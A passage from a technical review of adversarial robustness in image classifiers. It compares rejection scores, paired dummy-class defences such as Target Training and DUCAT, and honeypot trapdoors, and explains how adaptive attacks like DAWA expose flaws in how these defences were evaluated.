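| ℓ0, ε = 10 | 74.4% | 36.9% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a three-pixel border | 78.7% | 72.1% | 66.1% |

CCAT did worse than both alternatives against the attack it trained on, although the TRADES network was about ten times larger. It did better against attacks that used other norms. Before any rejection, its error on clean images was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training. When an attack started from random noise and changed the image to raise the network's confidence, CCAT accepted none of the resulting images, while the adversarially trained network accepted 75%.

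On SVHN, the most effective of 84 attack runs produced an error of 23.6% for CCAT, and all 84 combined produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack. But CCAT's error rose so much when the attacks were combined that its true error may be higher than 39.1%.

### True and rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues identify the ideal rejection score as true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the true class, whichever class it predicts. Suppose a system first rejects every input whose ordinary confidence is at most ½, so that the predicted class of every remaining input has a probability above ½. If the prediction is right, that probability is also the true confidence. If it is wrong, the true class has a probability below ½. A second threshold at ½, applied to true confidence, therefore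 separates the remaining right and wrong predictions perfectly.

No deployed system can use this test, because true confidence depends on the true label. Pang and colleagues therefore train a substitute, rectified confidence:

R(x) = confidence(x) · A(x), with A(x) between 0 and 1.

The ideal value of A is true confidence divided by confidence, which is 1 for a correct prediction and lower for a wrong one. A small extra branch of the network computes A and is trained on attacked images to make R match true confidence. In the standard set-up, those images come from an attack on the classifier alone, though the training objective also allows a joint attack.

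They prove that the separation survives if A is accurate enough. Let ξ be a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and confidence p is above 1/(2 − ξ), then R is above ½ for every correct prediction and below ½ for every wrong one. The proof takes two lines:

- correct prediction: R ≥ p(1 − ξ/2) > ½
- wrong prediction: R ≤ (1 − p) + pξ/2 = 1 − p(1 − ξ/2) < ½

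For ξ = 0.5, A may differ from its ideal value by up to 0.25, and confidence must exceed 0.67. A version of the theorem also holds when the ratio between A and its ideal value is limited instead of the difference.

The condition on A has to hold at the image the attacker chooses. Suppose the attacker finds an image where the network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.92 and A is 0.9. R is then 0.83, so the system accepts the wrong label. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the ideal A there is at most 0.09 and the condition fails. Nobody can check the condition during use, since ξ depends on the true label. To guarantee it at every point within the budget, a designer would need a certified bound on A. The theorem therefore replaces the problem of building a robust classifier with that of building a robust A, and Pang and colleagues offer only a rough argument that the second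 is easier.

They mostly used R alone as the rejection score. They designed five attacks that tried to fool the classifier and raise R at the same time, and report that their method outperformed the alternatives. They also measured the smallest ℓ∞ change that produced a wrong label with R above its median on the training data. This change was 2.6 times as large as the one needed to fool the classifier alone. For a competing detector that scores inputs by an energy function, the required change was almost the same (37.5 against 38.6). The median is a much stricter threshold than one that rejects 5% of correct predictions, so a real system would be easier to evade.

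### Later tests of the four methods

Pang and colleagues retrained the earlier methods on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network and compared them with their own, using attacks that targeted only the classifier. The table shows accuracy on accepted images at a perturbation size of 8/255, with each threshold set to reject at most 5% of correct predictions. The multi-target attack tries each wrong class in turn.

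| Training and rejection score | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Multi-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, confidence | 86.07% | 57.62% | 53.69% |
| CARL | 85.54% | 51.67% | 46.17% |
| ATRO | 73.42% | 36.04% | 32.53% |
| CCAT, confidence | 92.44% | 51.68% | 34.21% |
| TRADES, rectified confidence | 86.47% | 58.52% | 54.83% |
| Adversarial training, rectified confidence | 86.91% | 58.21% | 56.18% |

CARL and ATRO did worse than a plain threshold on a TRADES network, even though the attacker ignored their rejectors. CARL's score had an AUC of 0.539 for separating right from wrong predictions under PGD, hardly better than chance. ATRO may have done poorly partly because it was adapted to ten classes, while its theory covers only two. CCAT lost more than 17 points when the attack changed, probably because aiming at a particular wrong class also raises that class's probability, which gets the input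 past the threshold.

With ordinary adversarial training, a plain confidence threshold gave 57.30% under PGD, only 0.9 points less than rectified confidence.

In the same paper, the network with rectified confidence had a misleadingly high accuracy of 84.32% on accepted images under AutoAttack, far above the 58.21% under PGD. AutoAttack returns the clean image whenever it fails, and it isn't optimized to make the network confident in its wrong predictions. The rejector therefore only had to distinguish clean images from misclassified ones that weren't designed to fool it.

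Chen and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison, with joint attacks on three of these rejection scores. Their attack maximises the logarithm of each wrong class's probability in turn for a confidence threshold, and the logarithm of that probability times A for rectified confidence. Each search ran for 200 steps, and they also ran AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy with rejection.

| Defence | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
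|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence | 91.6% | 0.0% | 46.1% | 11.8% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| TRADES, confidence | 94.0% | 0.0% | 52.9% | 12.6% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| CCAT | 83.2% | 75.5% | 45.3% | 5.5% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Rectified confidence | 91.2% | 0.0% | 44.8% | 11.5% | 48.8% | 11.3% |

At the training budgets, rectified confidence scored slightly below a plain threshold on all three datasets. The differences of 4 to 13 images out of 1,000 are too small to show that it is worse, but there is no sign of the earlier gain. CCAT's clear lead over adversarial training on SVHN also disappeared. CCAT still succeeds only on MNIST at the larger budget, where the other three methods fail completely, but an attacker can make that model reject almost any image. Chen and colleagues used only ℓ∞ attacks, so they did not retest CCAT's advantage under other norms.

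This is the best-tested evidence on these scores, and it favours the simplest method, a confidence threshold. Even so, a system with such a threshold fails on half of the CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 8/255.

### Training for better uncertainty

Sournac and colleagues proposed the newest method, Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT), in 2026. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives numbers α(1), …, α(K), and the probability of class i is α(i) divided by their sum. The system rejects an input when the entropy of these probabilities is too high, meaning the probability is spread over many classes.

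The training loss has two parts. One fits the labels of clean images and discourages evidence for wrong classes. The other penalises the change in log α between a clean image and its attacked copy, and the training attack searches for the copy that maximises this change. Keeping log α stable limits how much an attacker can change both the predicted class and the entropy. The proof assumes that the attack changes log α by at most a given amount, which training doesn't guarantee on new images.

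Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other kinds of adversarial training on the same wide CIFAR-10 network, using four kinds of data augmentation. Averaged over clean and attacked images, EV-AT's accuracy was 71.84%, against 70.29% for the best earlier compromise between accuracy and uncertainty. They measured the quality of rejection by AUGRC, the share of inputs that the system accepts and mislabels, averaged over all acceptance rates. EV-AT improved it from 7.68 to 6.52. Tests of EV-AT variants suggest that little of this gain comes from the special training attack. With an ordinary cross-entropy attack in training, AUGRC was 6.38, slightly better than the full method's 6.67 under the same augmentation. With an ordinary loss on clean images, it was worse, at 7.88.

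The attacked images came from AutoAttack, which is a problem here for the same reason as before. If a network's error rate is e, a score that ranked every error as more uncertain than every correct answer would have an AUGRC of e²/2. With basic augmentation, EV-AT had 55.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its ideal AUGRC was 10.0. Its measured AUGRC was 10.7, and a random ranking would have scored 22.3. Plain adversarial training came slightly closer to its own ideal, with 12.3 against an ideal of 11.7. These rankings are suspiciously good for attacked images, probably because AutoAttack made the errors easy to spot. In the PGD tests by Pang and colleagues, confidence had an AUC of only 0.77.

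Sournac and colleagues also tested with PGD, but PGD on the usual loss isn't designed to lower entropy either. The attack Chen and colleagues used against confidence thresholds would be a natural next test, because pushing one wrong class's probability towards one also pushes the entropy towards zero.

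## Paired dummy classes that are mapped back to real classes

When a system rejects an input, whether through a threshold or a trained rejector, the user gets no answer. Paired dummy classes avoid this because the system reports output y + K as class y. Blerta Lindqvist of Aalto University published such a design in 2020, and Wang and colleagues another in 2024. Both reported much higher accuracy under some attacks than with ordinary adversarial training. Neither system rejects anything, so the way rejections are scored can't explain these results. Either the networks are harder to fool, or the attacks used the wrong objective.

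### Target Training

Lindqvist (2020), in *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, starts from the way many attacks search. Carlini and Wagner's attack, for example, minimises a sum of two terms, which in its basic form is

c · ‖δ‖² + loss(x + δ, l),

where δ is the perturbation, l is a wrong label and c sets the weight of the first term. The attack therefore looks for the nearest point at which a wrong label wins. Lindqvist's defence, Target Training, places a harmless "wrong" label at no distance at all:

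1. Take a batch of images with their labels y.
2. Add a second, unaltered copy of each image with the label y + K.
3. Train the 2K-output network on both copies with ordinary cross-entropy.

To classify an image, the system adds the two probabilities of each pair and reports the class with the largest sum:

ŷ = argmax over i ≤ K of p(i) + p(i + K).

This rule can give a different prediction from taking the highest of the 2K outputs. If class 1 and its dummy each have a probability of 0.3 and class 2 has 0.4, the prediction is class 1 under the sum but class 2 under the highest single output.

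The network receives each image with two contradictory labels, so the best it can do is divide its probability equally. Let P be the total probability of the pair and s the share of P on the real class. The average loss over the two copies is then

−½ log p(y) − ½ log p(y + K) = −log P − ½ log s(1 − s).

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy of the merged class. The second depends only on the split and is lowest at s = ½. Neither term involves a perturbed image, so there is no reason to expect the summed classifier to resist attacks better than an ordinary network.

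An attack on the 2K raw outputs can still fail almost every time. Suppose a clean image has a probability of 0.508 on its real class and 0.492 on the dummy. Moving just 0.01 from the real class to the dummy makes the dummy the top output, whereas any other class would have to rise from nearly zero. An attack that minimises distortion therefore stops at the dummy after a tiny change. The system then adds the pair's probabilities together and reports the correct class.

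Lindqvist published the output probabilities of ten CIFAR-10 images before and after a Carlini-Wagner attack. Four of them are typical.

| Image | Before: real class, dummy | After: real class, dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.405, 0.583 | 0.491, 0.486 |
| Cat | 0.602, 0.398 | 0.470, 0.528 |
| Horse | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.490, 0.510 |
| Truck | 0.471, 0.529 | 0.503, 0.497 |

In all ten images, the attack reversed the order within the leading pair but did not change the system's answer. The network misclassified one image, a deer, as a horse both before and after the attack. For the airplane and the truck, the dummy class ranked first before the attack, and the attack moved the image to the correct real class. This can only happen if the attack treats a class and its dummy as different answers.

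Some attacks can change an image more than is needed to fool the network. PGD can use the whole perturbation budget, and the Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting κ that makes it continue until the wrong logit leads by κ. For these attacks, Lindqvist replaced the second copy of each image with an attacked version, again labelled y + K, and trained a separate network for each attack. Lindqvist also suggested using 3K outputs to cover two kinds of attack at once.

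The protection carries over to only some other attacks. A network trained on images from the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack with κ = 40 kept 71.3% accuracy under the same attack with κ = 0 and 75.8% under DeepFool, but only 10.0% under PGD. A network trained on PGD images kept 76.3% accuracy under PGD, but 12.8% under the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack with κ = 0 and 15.0% under DeepFool. In both networks, the images used to train the dummy class lie some distance from the clean image, so an attack may reach a wrong class before it reaches the dummy class.

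### The summing layer and the attack

In a second version of the method in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, Lindqvist (2021) summed the pairs in a final layer of the network and repeated the attacks. The CIFAR-10 network was small, with six convolutional layers. Lindqvist also ran what the paper calls an adaptive attack, making the adversarial images on a copy of the network without the summing layer and then testing them on the full network.

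The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lindqvist made the attacked images for the 2021 tests with the software libraries CleverHans and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).

| Attack | Library in 2021 | Undefended, 2021 | Target Training, 2020 | Main test, 2021 | "Adaptive" test, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2, κ = 0 | CleverHans | 8.5% | 85.6% | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| DeepFool | CleverHans | 8.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
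| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2, κ = 40 | CleverHans | 7.9% | 77.7% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ | ART | 23.6% | 84.2% | 21.3% | 84.2% |
| PGD, ε = 8 | ART | 10.9% | 76.3% | 7.1% | 76.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | ART | 17.6% | 72.1% | 72.0% | 72.1% |

Under PGD, accuracy was 7.1% in the main test and 76.3% in the "adaptive" one. The name is backwards, because an adaptive attack should use the deployed rule, and this test removes the summing layer that implements it. The 76.3% and 84.2% therefore measure how well images that fool a different classifier, one with 2K separate classes, also fool the deployed system. Both figures are identical to those from 2020, when the network had no summing layer.

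Lindqvist blames the poor result against PGD on the network's small size. But an adversarially trained network of the same size kept 76.2% accuracy in the same test, and size can't explain why accuracy rose by 69 points when a layer with no weights was removed from the attack.

PGD images made on an undefended network reduced Target Training's accuracy to 36.8% in the 2020 paper and 10.8% in the 2021 paper. An attacker with no access to the defended network therefore did far more damage than a white-box attacker using its 2K outputs, which Athalye and colleagues list as a symptom of gradient masking. Lindqvist ruled out gradient masking partly because accuracy stayed at 89.0% under ZOO, a black-box version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. However, the undefended network kept 81.5%, so ZOO hardly worked on either network.

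The high scores against the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack (84.8%) and DeepFool (86.6%) probably have the same cause, even in the main test. They are almost as high as the defended network's clean accuracy of 86.7%, and nothing in the loss explains such robustness. Removing the summing layer from these attacks also made almost no difference. If they had used the layer in the main test, removing it should have changed the scores, as it did for the Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ attack.

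The choice of software could explain this. Both attacks work on logits, and the last logits in this network are the 2K values that enter softmax, because the summing layer comes after softmax and outputs probabilities. If CleverHans used those 2K values, the attacks bypassed the summing layer in both tests.

Running the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack for ten times as many iterations also made it slightly less effective, with accuracy rising from 84.76% to 84.88%. Lindqvist lists this among the evidence for the defence, but one would also expect it if the extra iterations only brought the attacked image closer to the original, just across the boundary between the true class and its dummy.

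All this is inferred from published figures and doesn't demonstrate a fault in the library. The FGSM result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because ART produced those images too and the score hardly changed. Ordinary adversarial training on FGSM images did equally well, at 71.8%, and training against a single-step attack often produces a network that resists only that attack. Running the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack on the summed outputs would show which explanation is right.

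Some of the attacks seem to have been weak even against undefended networks. An undefended MNIST network kept 90.7% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3, which normally reduces such a network's accuracy to almost zero. A targeted Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack lowered the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.0%, and the κ = 40 version raised it to 85.7%. Lindqvist concludes that targeted attacks are weaker than untargeted ones and uses untargeted attacks for the main results. A fault in the set-up is more likely, since Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks usually succeed on nearly every image against an undefended network.

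A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong class, so nothing in its objective makes it stop at the dummy of the true class. In 2020, Lindqvist named targeted attacks as one of two kinds that could defeat Target Training, and excluded them from the threat model.

### Images that defeat several robust networks

Wang and colleagues arrived at the same 2K outputs in a different way. They trained 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of adversarial training and attacked each with ten steps of PGD. For more than 80% of the test images, the attack either failed on all four networks or succeeded on all four. Up to 40% of the attacked images fooled every network. Images that fooled the network they were made for also tended to fool the other three.

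Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against requiring a clean image and its attacked version to be in the same class, as all four methods do. They argue that hard attacked images should be allowed in a different class.

The overlap has simpler explanations. The networks share an architecture and a training set. They also label only 78% to 83% of clean images correctly, so many of the images that "always fail" may be ones they mislabel without any attack.

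Not every adversarially trained network fails on all of these images. The leading network on RobustBench fails on only about 26% of images under a stronger set of attacks. If all four smaller networks fail on the same 40% of images, the leading network must classify at least a third of those correctly. It is much larger and had far more training data, but its training still assigned the clean and attacked versions of an image to the same class.

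### The labels and the loss in DUCAT

Wang and colleagues call their method dummy classes-based adversarial training (DUCAT). It gives each image a "two-hot" label, which divides the target probability between the real class and its dummy:

- clean image x: 0.75 on y and 0.25 on y + K
- attacked image x′: 0 on y and 1 on y + K

The loss for each image gives the two versions equal weight:

½ [ −0.75 log p(y | x) − 0.25 log p(y + K | x) ] − ½ log p(y + K | x′).

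These settings split only the clean label, despite the name. When Wang and colleagues varied the weights, they got the best results with 0.7 to 0.8 on the real class for clean images and 0.9 to 1 on the dummy class for attacked images.

DUCAT maps the highest of the 2K outputs back to its real class, whereas Target Training adds the two outputs in each pair. If a network fits the clean label exactly, the real class's logit is only log 3, or about 1.1, higher than the dummy's. An attack that tries to raise any other output above the real class therefore succeeds with the dummy first. Wang and colleagues intend this, and describe each dummy as the easiest target for an attack on images of its class.

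Splitting the probabilities into P and s again shows what the loss teaches. The part that depends on the merged classes is

−½ log P(x) − ½ log P(x′).

This is adversarial training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, with one shared class for both. The rest of the loss only decides which member of the pair gets the probability. The requirement that Wang and colleagues set out to relax therefore returns once the system merges the pairs. (The formula merges by adding, while DUCAT takes the higher output, but the two rules agree whenever one output holds more than half the probability.)

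DUCAT still differs from the usual method in other ways. The network must also learn to tell clean images from attacked ones. It trains on both kinds of image, whereas the plain adversarial training it is compared with uses only attacked ones, and this alone could account for part of its higher clean accuracy. The training attack also differs from an attack on the finished system. Wang and colleagues define the training attack by whether a wrong class leads among the K real outputs, so it doesn't search for images on which the dummy of a wrong class wins.

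DUCAT adds the dummy classes late in training. On CIFAR-10, the network goes through 105 epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary adversarial training, then uses the new labels for the last 25. Starting five epochs earlier produced a gap of up to 20 percentage points between accuracy under ten-step PGD and under AutoAttack. Starting at epoch 120 left too little time to learn, which lowered both clean and robust accuracy. The late start also lets a developer apply DUCAT to an existing robust network without retraining it from scratch. On average, DUCAT adds about 13% to the time per epoch.

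### The version with hard labels

Wang and colleagues also tested the most obvious labelling, which puts clean images wholly in class y and attacked images wholly in class y + K. A network trained this way had surprisingly high accuracy on clean images and under ten-step PGD, the attack used in training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. They conclude that it had overfitted to the training attack.

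Target Training had used the same labels against PGD. Its network also seemed robust at first, but its accuracy fell to 7.1% when the attack included the summing layer. The outlier class that Grosse and colleagues trained on FGSM images failed similarly against JSMA.

The standard version of DUCAT differs from this failed labelling only in moving a quarter of each clean label to the dummy. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared label links the two classes, so that an image too hard for one goes to the other instead of an unrelated class. Another possible explanation, less favourable to DUCAT, is that the softer label keeps the scores of the real class and its dummy close together on every image, including unfamiliar ones, so AutoAttack's searches may end at the dummy more often. With hard labels, the real class can score far above its dummy, and an attack may reach a wrong class first.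 Counting only correct answers after the mapping doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Results under AutoAttack

The next table shows results for 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. PGD-AT is plain adversarial training. MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies. Consistency-AT augments each image in two different ways, attacks both versions, and trains the network to make similar predictions on them.

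| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.92% | 46.74% | 51.81% | 50.34% |
| PGD-AT with DUCAT | 88.81% | 58.61% | 65.10% | 62.71% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 52.14% | 51.88% |
| TRADES with DUCAT | 77.74% | 48.17% | 52.66% | 51.98% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 53.61% | 52.83% |
| MART with DUCAT | 80.65% | 50.18% | 58.42% | 57.81% |
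| Consistency-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 53.20% | 51.68% |
| Consistency-AT with DUCAT | 89.51% | 57.18% | 66.83% | 63.80% |

Adding DUCAT to PGD-AT appears to remove much of the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, with accuracy rising by 5.9 points on clean images and 11.9 under AutoAttack. The second gain puts DUCAT level with the best 18-layer entry on RobustBench, even though DUCAT uses no synthetic images. Wang and colleagues also compared it with 18 published methods that address the trade-off, the best of which had 53.65% accuracy under AutoAttack.

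These tests had the same form as Lindqvist's "adaptive" one, because the attacks used the 2K outputs and the system applied the mapping afterwards. The network that scored 58.61% fell to 29.52% under Yu and colleagues' attack for the paired rule, well below PGD-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack. Most of DUCAT's apparent gain in robustness therefore came from the objective of the attacks in these tests, although its higher accuracy on clean images is real.

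The scores at other perturbation budgets have an odd pattern as well.

| Budget | PGD-AT | PGD-AT with DUCAT |
|---|---|---|
| none | 82.92% | 88.81% |
| 2/255 | 71.43% | 74.70% |
| 4/255 | 63.90% | 68.93% |
| 8/255 | 46.74% | 58.61% |
| 16/255 | 13.70% | 28.00% |
| 32/255 | 0.39% | 6.74% |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, AutoAttack lowers DUCAT's accuracy by 14.1 points and PGD-AT's by 11.5. At 16/255, DUCAT loses less than PGD-AT, 60.8 points compared with 69.2. Wang and colleagues attribute the result at large budgets to better recognition of attacked images in general. But DUCAT was trained to assign images with perturbations of up to 8/255 to the dummy classes, so larger perturbations may just move an image deeper into its own dummy class.

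On datasets with more classes, nearly all of the gain is on clean images. With PGD-AT on CIFAR-100 (100 classes), DUCAT raised clean accuracy from 56.56% to 70.71%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 25.02% to 25.20%. On Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), a larger network gained 14.8 points on clean images and lost 1.35 points under AutoAttack.

TRADES hardly benefits from DUCAT on CIFAR-10, gaining 0.55 points under AutoAttack and losing 1.9 on clean images. Wang and colleagues trace this to its training images. The other three methods train on images that PGD has pushed towards a wrong label. TRADES instead uses images chosen to make the network's prediction differ most from its prediction on the clean image. Such images tend to mark out the decision boundary, and Wang and colleagues think they give the dummy classes less of a pattern to learn. TRADES also penalises differences between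 clean and attacked predictions, and if that penalty stays in the loss, it works directly against labels that separate clean images from attacked ones. Both explanations imply that DUCAT raises the score under standard attacks only when attacked images are assigned to the dummy classes.

### Earlier uses of dummy classes

Wang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, only one earlier work used the idea of a dummy class. It is *Frustratingly Easy Model Generalization by Dummy Risk Minimization* (2023), which introduced a method called DuRM. DuRM adds D outputs to a K-class network and pads every label with D zeros. With cross-entropy, the loss is

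−log [ exp z(y) / Σ exp z(i) ], summed over all K + D outputs.

DuRM adds D dummy classes to improve accuracy on new data, not to defend against attacks. No training image belongs to a dummy class, so training pushes the dummy logits down. With D = 0, the method is ordinary training. According to Wang and colleagues, D is typically one or two, no input is expected to be classified as a dummy, and combining DuRM with adversarial training brings no significant improvement. If a dummy never has the highest logit, an attack succeeds under the same condition as on a network without dummies.

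Target Training is a much closer precedent for DUCAT. Three years before DuRM, it doubled the outputs, labelled attacked images y + K and converted the dummies back to real classes. DUCAT adds the split labels, a late start and larger networks. In Lindqvist's 2021 results, accuracy under PGD depended almost entirely on whether the attack included the step that merges the pairs, which is the most useful warning for anyone testing such a design.

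### Honeypots without extra outputs

A decoy doesn't need an output of its own. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, plant deliberate weaknesses, which they call trapdoors, in an ordinary K-class network:

1. For each class t, choose a faint pattern, such as five small squares of random colour blended into the image at 10% strength.
2. Train the network to answer t whenever an image contains that pattern, and to classify other images normally.
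3. Record the average activations that the pattern produces in an inner layer, as the "signature" of class t.
4. When an input arrives, compare its activations with the signature of the predicted class, and flag the input as an attack if they are too similar.

An attack that searches for a small change that produces class t should find the trapdoor more easily than any natural weakness. With a trapdoor for every class, the detector detected at least 94% of images from each of six standard attacks on four datasets, and wrongly flagged 5% of clean images. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.04 percentage points.

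All the protection comes from the detector. Without it, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Shan and colleagues prove that an image whose activations are close enough to those of a trapdoor will very probably get the trapdoor's label. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every attack must produce such an image.

A trapdoor, like the dummy of the true class, gives the attack an easy place to stop. But when an image is classified as the dummy of its true class, DUCAT maps it back to that class, whereas the honeypot system can only flag the input. If the system rejects flagged inputs, any standard attack can force a rejection.

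Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, defeated the basic version within two and a half hours of first looking at the code. The first attack penalised similarity to the signature and lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

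The second attack targeted classification and detection one at a time. While the network still gave the correct label, each step raised the classification loss, leaving out the part of the gradient that would also affect detection. Once the label was wrong, each step only reduced the similarity to the signature. Within the original budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02. The detector caught none of the attacked images, even with a threshold that flagged 10% of clean ones.

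Keeping the signature secret doesn't help, because an attacker can estimate it. The defence relies on ordinary attacks falling into the trapdoors, so the attacker can run such an attack on many images and average the resulting activations.

Shan and colleagues report in their paper that Carlini's attacks break the basic design. They propose computing the signature from a random subset of neurons and planting several trapdoors per class, but call their evidence for these changes preliminary. Carlini did not test the amended version. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later used CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations of up to 8/255, to attack a honeypot detector whose signatures leave out a random sample of neurons. The team behind the defence confirmed that the attacked images evaded it.

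## Attacks on a class and its dummy at the same time

Carlini got past the honeypot defence by changing what the attack optimised, and the same approach works on paired dummy classes. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues published Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA), which lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy at the same time. On networks trained with DUCAT, it finds many adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses.

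### Why a standard attack ends in the dummy

DUCAT trains the network to give a clean image a probability of 0.75 on its real class and 0.25 on the dummy. If the network does this exactly, every other output has a probability of zero, and the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss is

0.25 (∇z(y + K) − ∇z(y)).

A PGD step therefore raises the dummy's score, lowers the real class's score and does not target the wrong classes. The gradient keeps this direction after the dummy overtakes the real class, for example when the dummy has probability 0.9 and the real class 0.1, so further steps only move the image deeper into the dummy class.

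In practice the wrong classes have small probabilities, and cross-entropy gives them a little weight, whereas the Carlini-Wagner margin gives them none while the dummy is the strongest competitor. The margin should therefore be an unusually poor loss for attacking a DUCAT network. In 100 steps, PGD on cross-entropy did lower the accuracy of PGD-AT with DUCAT further on CIFAR-10, to 62.71%, compared with 73.03% for the margin attack. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 29.56% and 48.60%. Croce and Hein had found the opposite order on models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, where the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin.

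MART with DUCAT is an exception. The two attacks did about equally well against it on CIFAR-10, and the margin attack did better on CIFAR-100 (29.66% against 34.32%). Its dummies probably catch fewer attacks.

Aiming at a particular wrong class doesn't fully solve the problem if the loss is the one in AutoAttack. The targeted form of APGD-DLR maximises

(z(t) − z(y)) / (z(π₁) − ½(z(π₃) + z(π₄))),

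where t is the target and π₁, π₃ and π₄ are the outputs with the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The numerator compares the target with the real class and leaves out the dummy. For three classes with logits (1, 2, 0; 5, 0, 0), true class 1 and target 2, the loss is positive, but the system still answers 1 because the dummy has a logit of 5. The divisor can even make matters worse. If the dummy leads while z(t) is still below z(y), raising the dummy brings the negative loss closer to zero, which counts as progress.

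AutoAttack's nine targets also cover at most half of the 18 outputs that would give a wrong answer on a DUCAT network for CIFAR-10.

### Which function AutoAttack attacked

AutoAttack needs a function that turns an image into a list of scores. For a DUCAT network, an evaluator could supply the raw 2K logits and apply the mapping to the predictions on the finished images. The evaluator could also modify AutoAttack to check the mapped label after each attack while still optimising the raw logits. Alternatively, the evaluator could supply K merged values, each the higher logit of a pair, so that the losses match the deployed rule.

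The choice matters because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the image is misclassified. It first sets aside any clean images that are already misclassified, then runs its four attacks in turn, starting with APGD-CE, each on only the images that have survived so far. With raw logits, an image that APGD-CE moves into its own dummy class counts as broken, so the other three attacks are never run on it. The mapping then turns the dummy back into the correct class, and the image counts as robust after a single unsuitable attack. A clean image whose dummy already has the highest logit wouldn't be attacked at all.

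Wang and colleagues don't state which function they gave AutoAttack, or whether it dropped the images it counted as broken before running its targeted attacks. They report using default settings and describe the mapping as separate from the network's computation, which suggests that they gave AutoAttack the raw logits and that it dropped those images. They must have applied the mapping before the final count, because otherwise every image in a dummy class would have counted as an error and DUCAT could hardly have outscored the plain networks. If AutoAttack did drop the images, the 58.61% for PGD-AT with DUCAT depends mostly on APGD-CE, and combining four attacks loses most of its usual advantage.

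AutoAttack has built-in warnings for randomised networks and for networks that output probabilities instead of logits, among other problems, but none for outputs that a system later renames.

Yu and colleagues don't settle the question. For all six models, their clean, PGD and AutoAttack scores match to two decimal places the three-run averages that Wang and colleagues had already published, so Yu and colleagues probably copied those scores. Neither paper reports running AutoAttack on the merged values.

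### The DAWA loss

An attack on a paired design succeeds when some other output exceeds both z(y) and z(y + K). Yu and colleagues start from the margin for this rule and write it as a weighted sum. If M is the highest logit outside the pair, then

max(z(y), z(y + K)) − M = α (z(y) − M) + (1 − α)(z(y + K) − M),

where α is 1 if the real class leads its dummy and 0 otherwise. They then make two changes. They replace each difference with a cross-entropy loss, and they replace the abrupt switch in α with a smooth one:

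L = α · CE(ẑ, y) + (1 − α) · CE(ẑ, y + K),

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c (z(y) − z(y + K)))).

CE(ẑ, j) is the cross-entropy with output j as the label. The constant c sets how sharply α switches between the two losses. At c = 0 they always have equal weight, and at a very large c only the loss for the leading member of the pair counts. The attack treats α as a fixed number when it computes the gradient.

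The rescaled logits ẑ are the raw logits divided by the gap between the two highest. The rescaling comes from MIFPE, an earlier attack loss by Yu and Cheng-Zhong Xu that reduces rounding errors in gradients. After rescaling, the top two logits differ by exactly 1, so the highest probability can't exceed 0.73. This keeps the cross-entropy gradient from becoming zero when the network is very confident. The attack as a whole still depends on the scale of the logits, because α uses the raw ones. If a designer multiplied every logit by ten, the attacker would have to divide c by ten to get the same attack.

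The complete attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the 2K logits and stop if an output outside the true pair is the highest.
3. Otherwise compute the gradient of L and move every colour value in the direction of its sign.
4. Combine the move with part of the previous one (momentum), and clip the result to the budget.
5. Repeat with a step size that falls to zero along a cosine curve.

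The stopping test in step 2 uses the deployed rule, so the attack continues on an image that is classified as its own dummy. Against PGD-AT with DUCAT, DAWA lowered accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in its entire run, which Yu and colleagues count as 4,900 iterations. After 100 steps of DAWA, accuracy was 32.01%. It was 65.14% after 100 steps of MIFPE, which uses the same rescaling but attacks only the real class, so the gain comes from including the dummy.

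A multi-target version adds runs aimed at particular wrong classes. For a target class t it maximises

−α · CE(ẑ, t) − (1 − α) · CE(ẑ, t + K),

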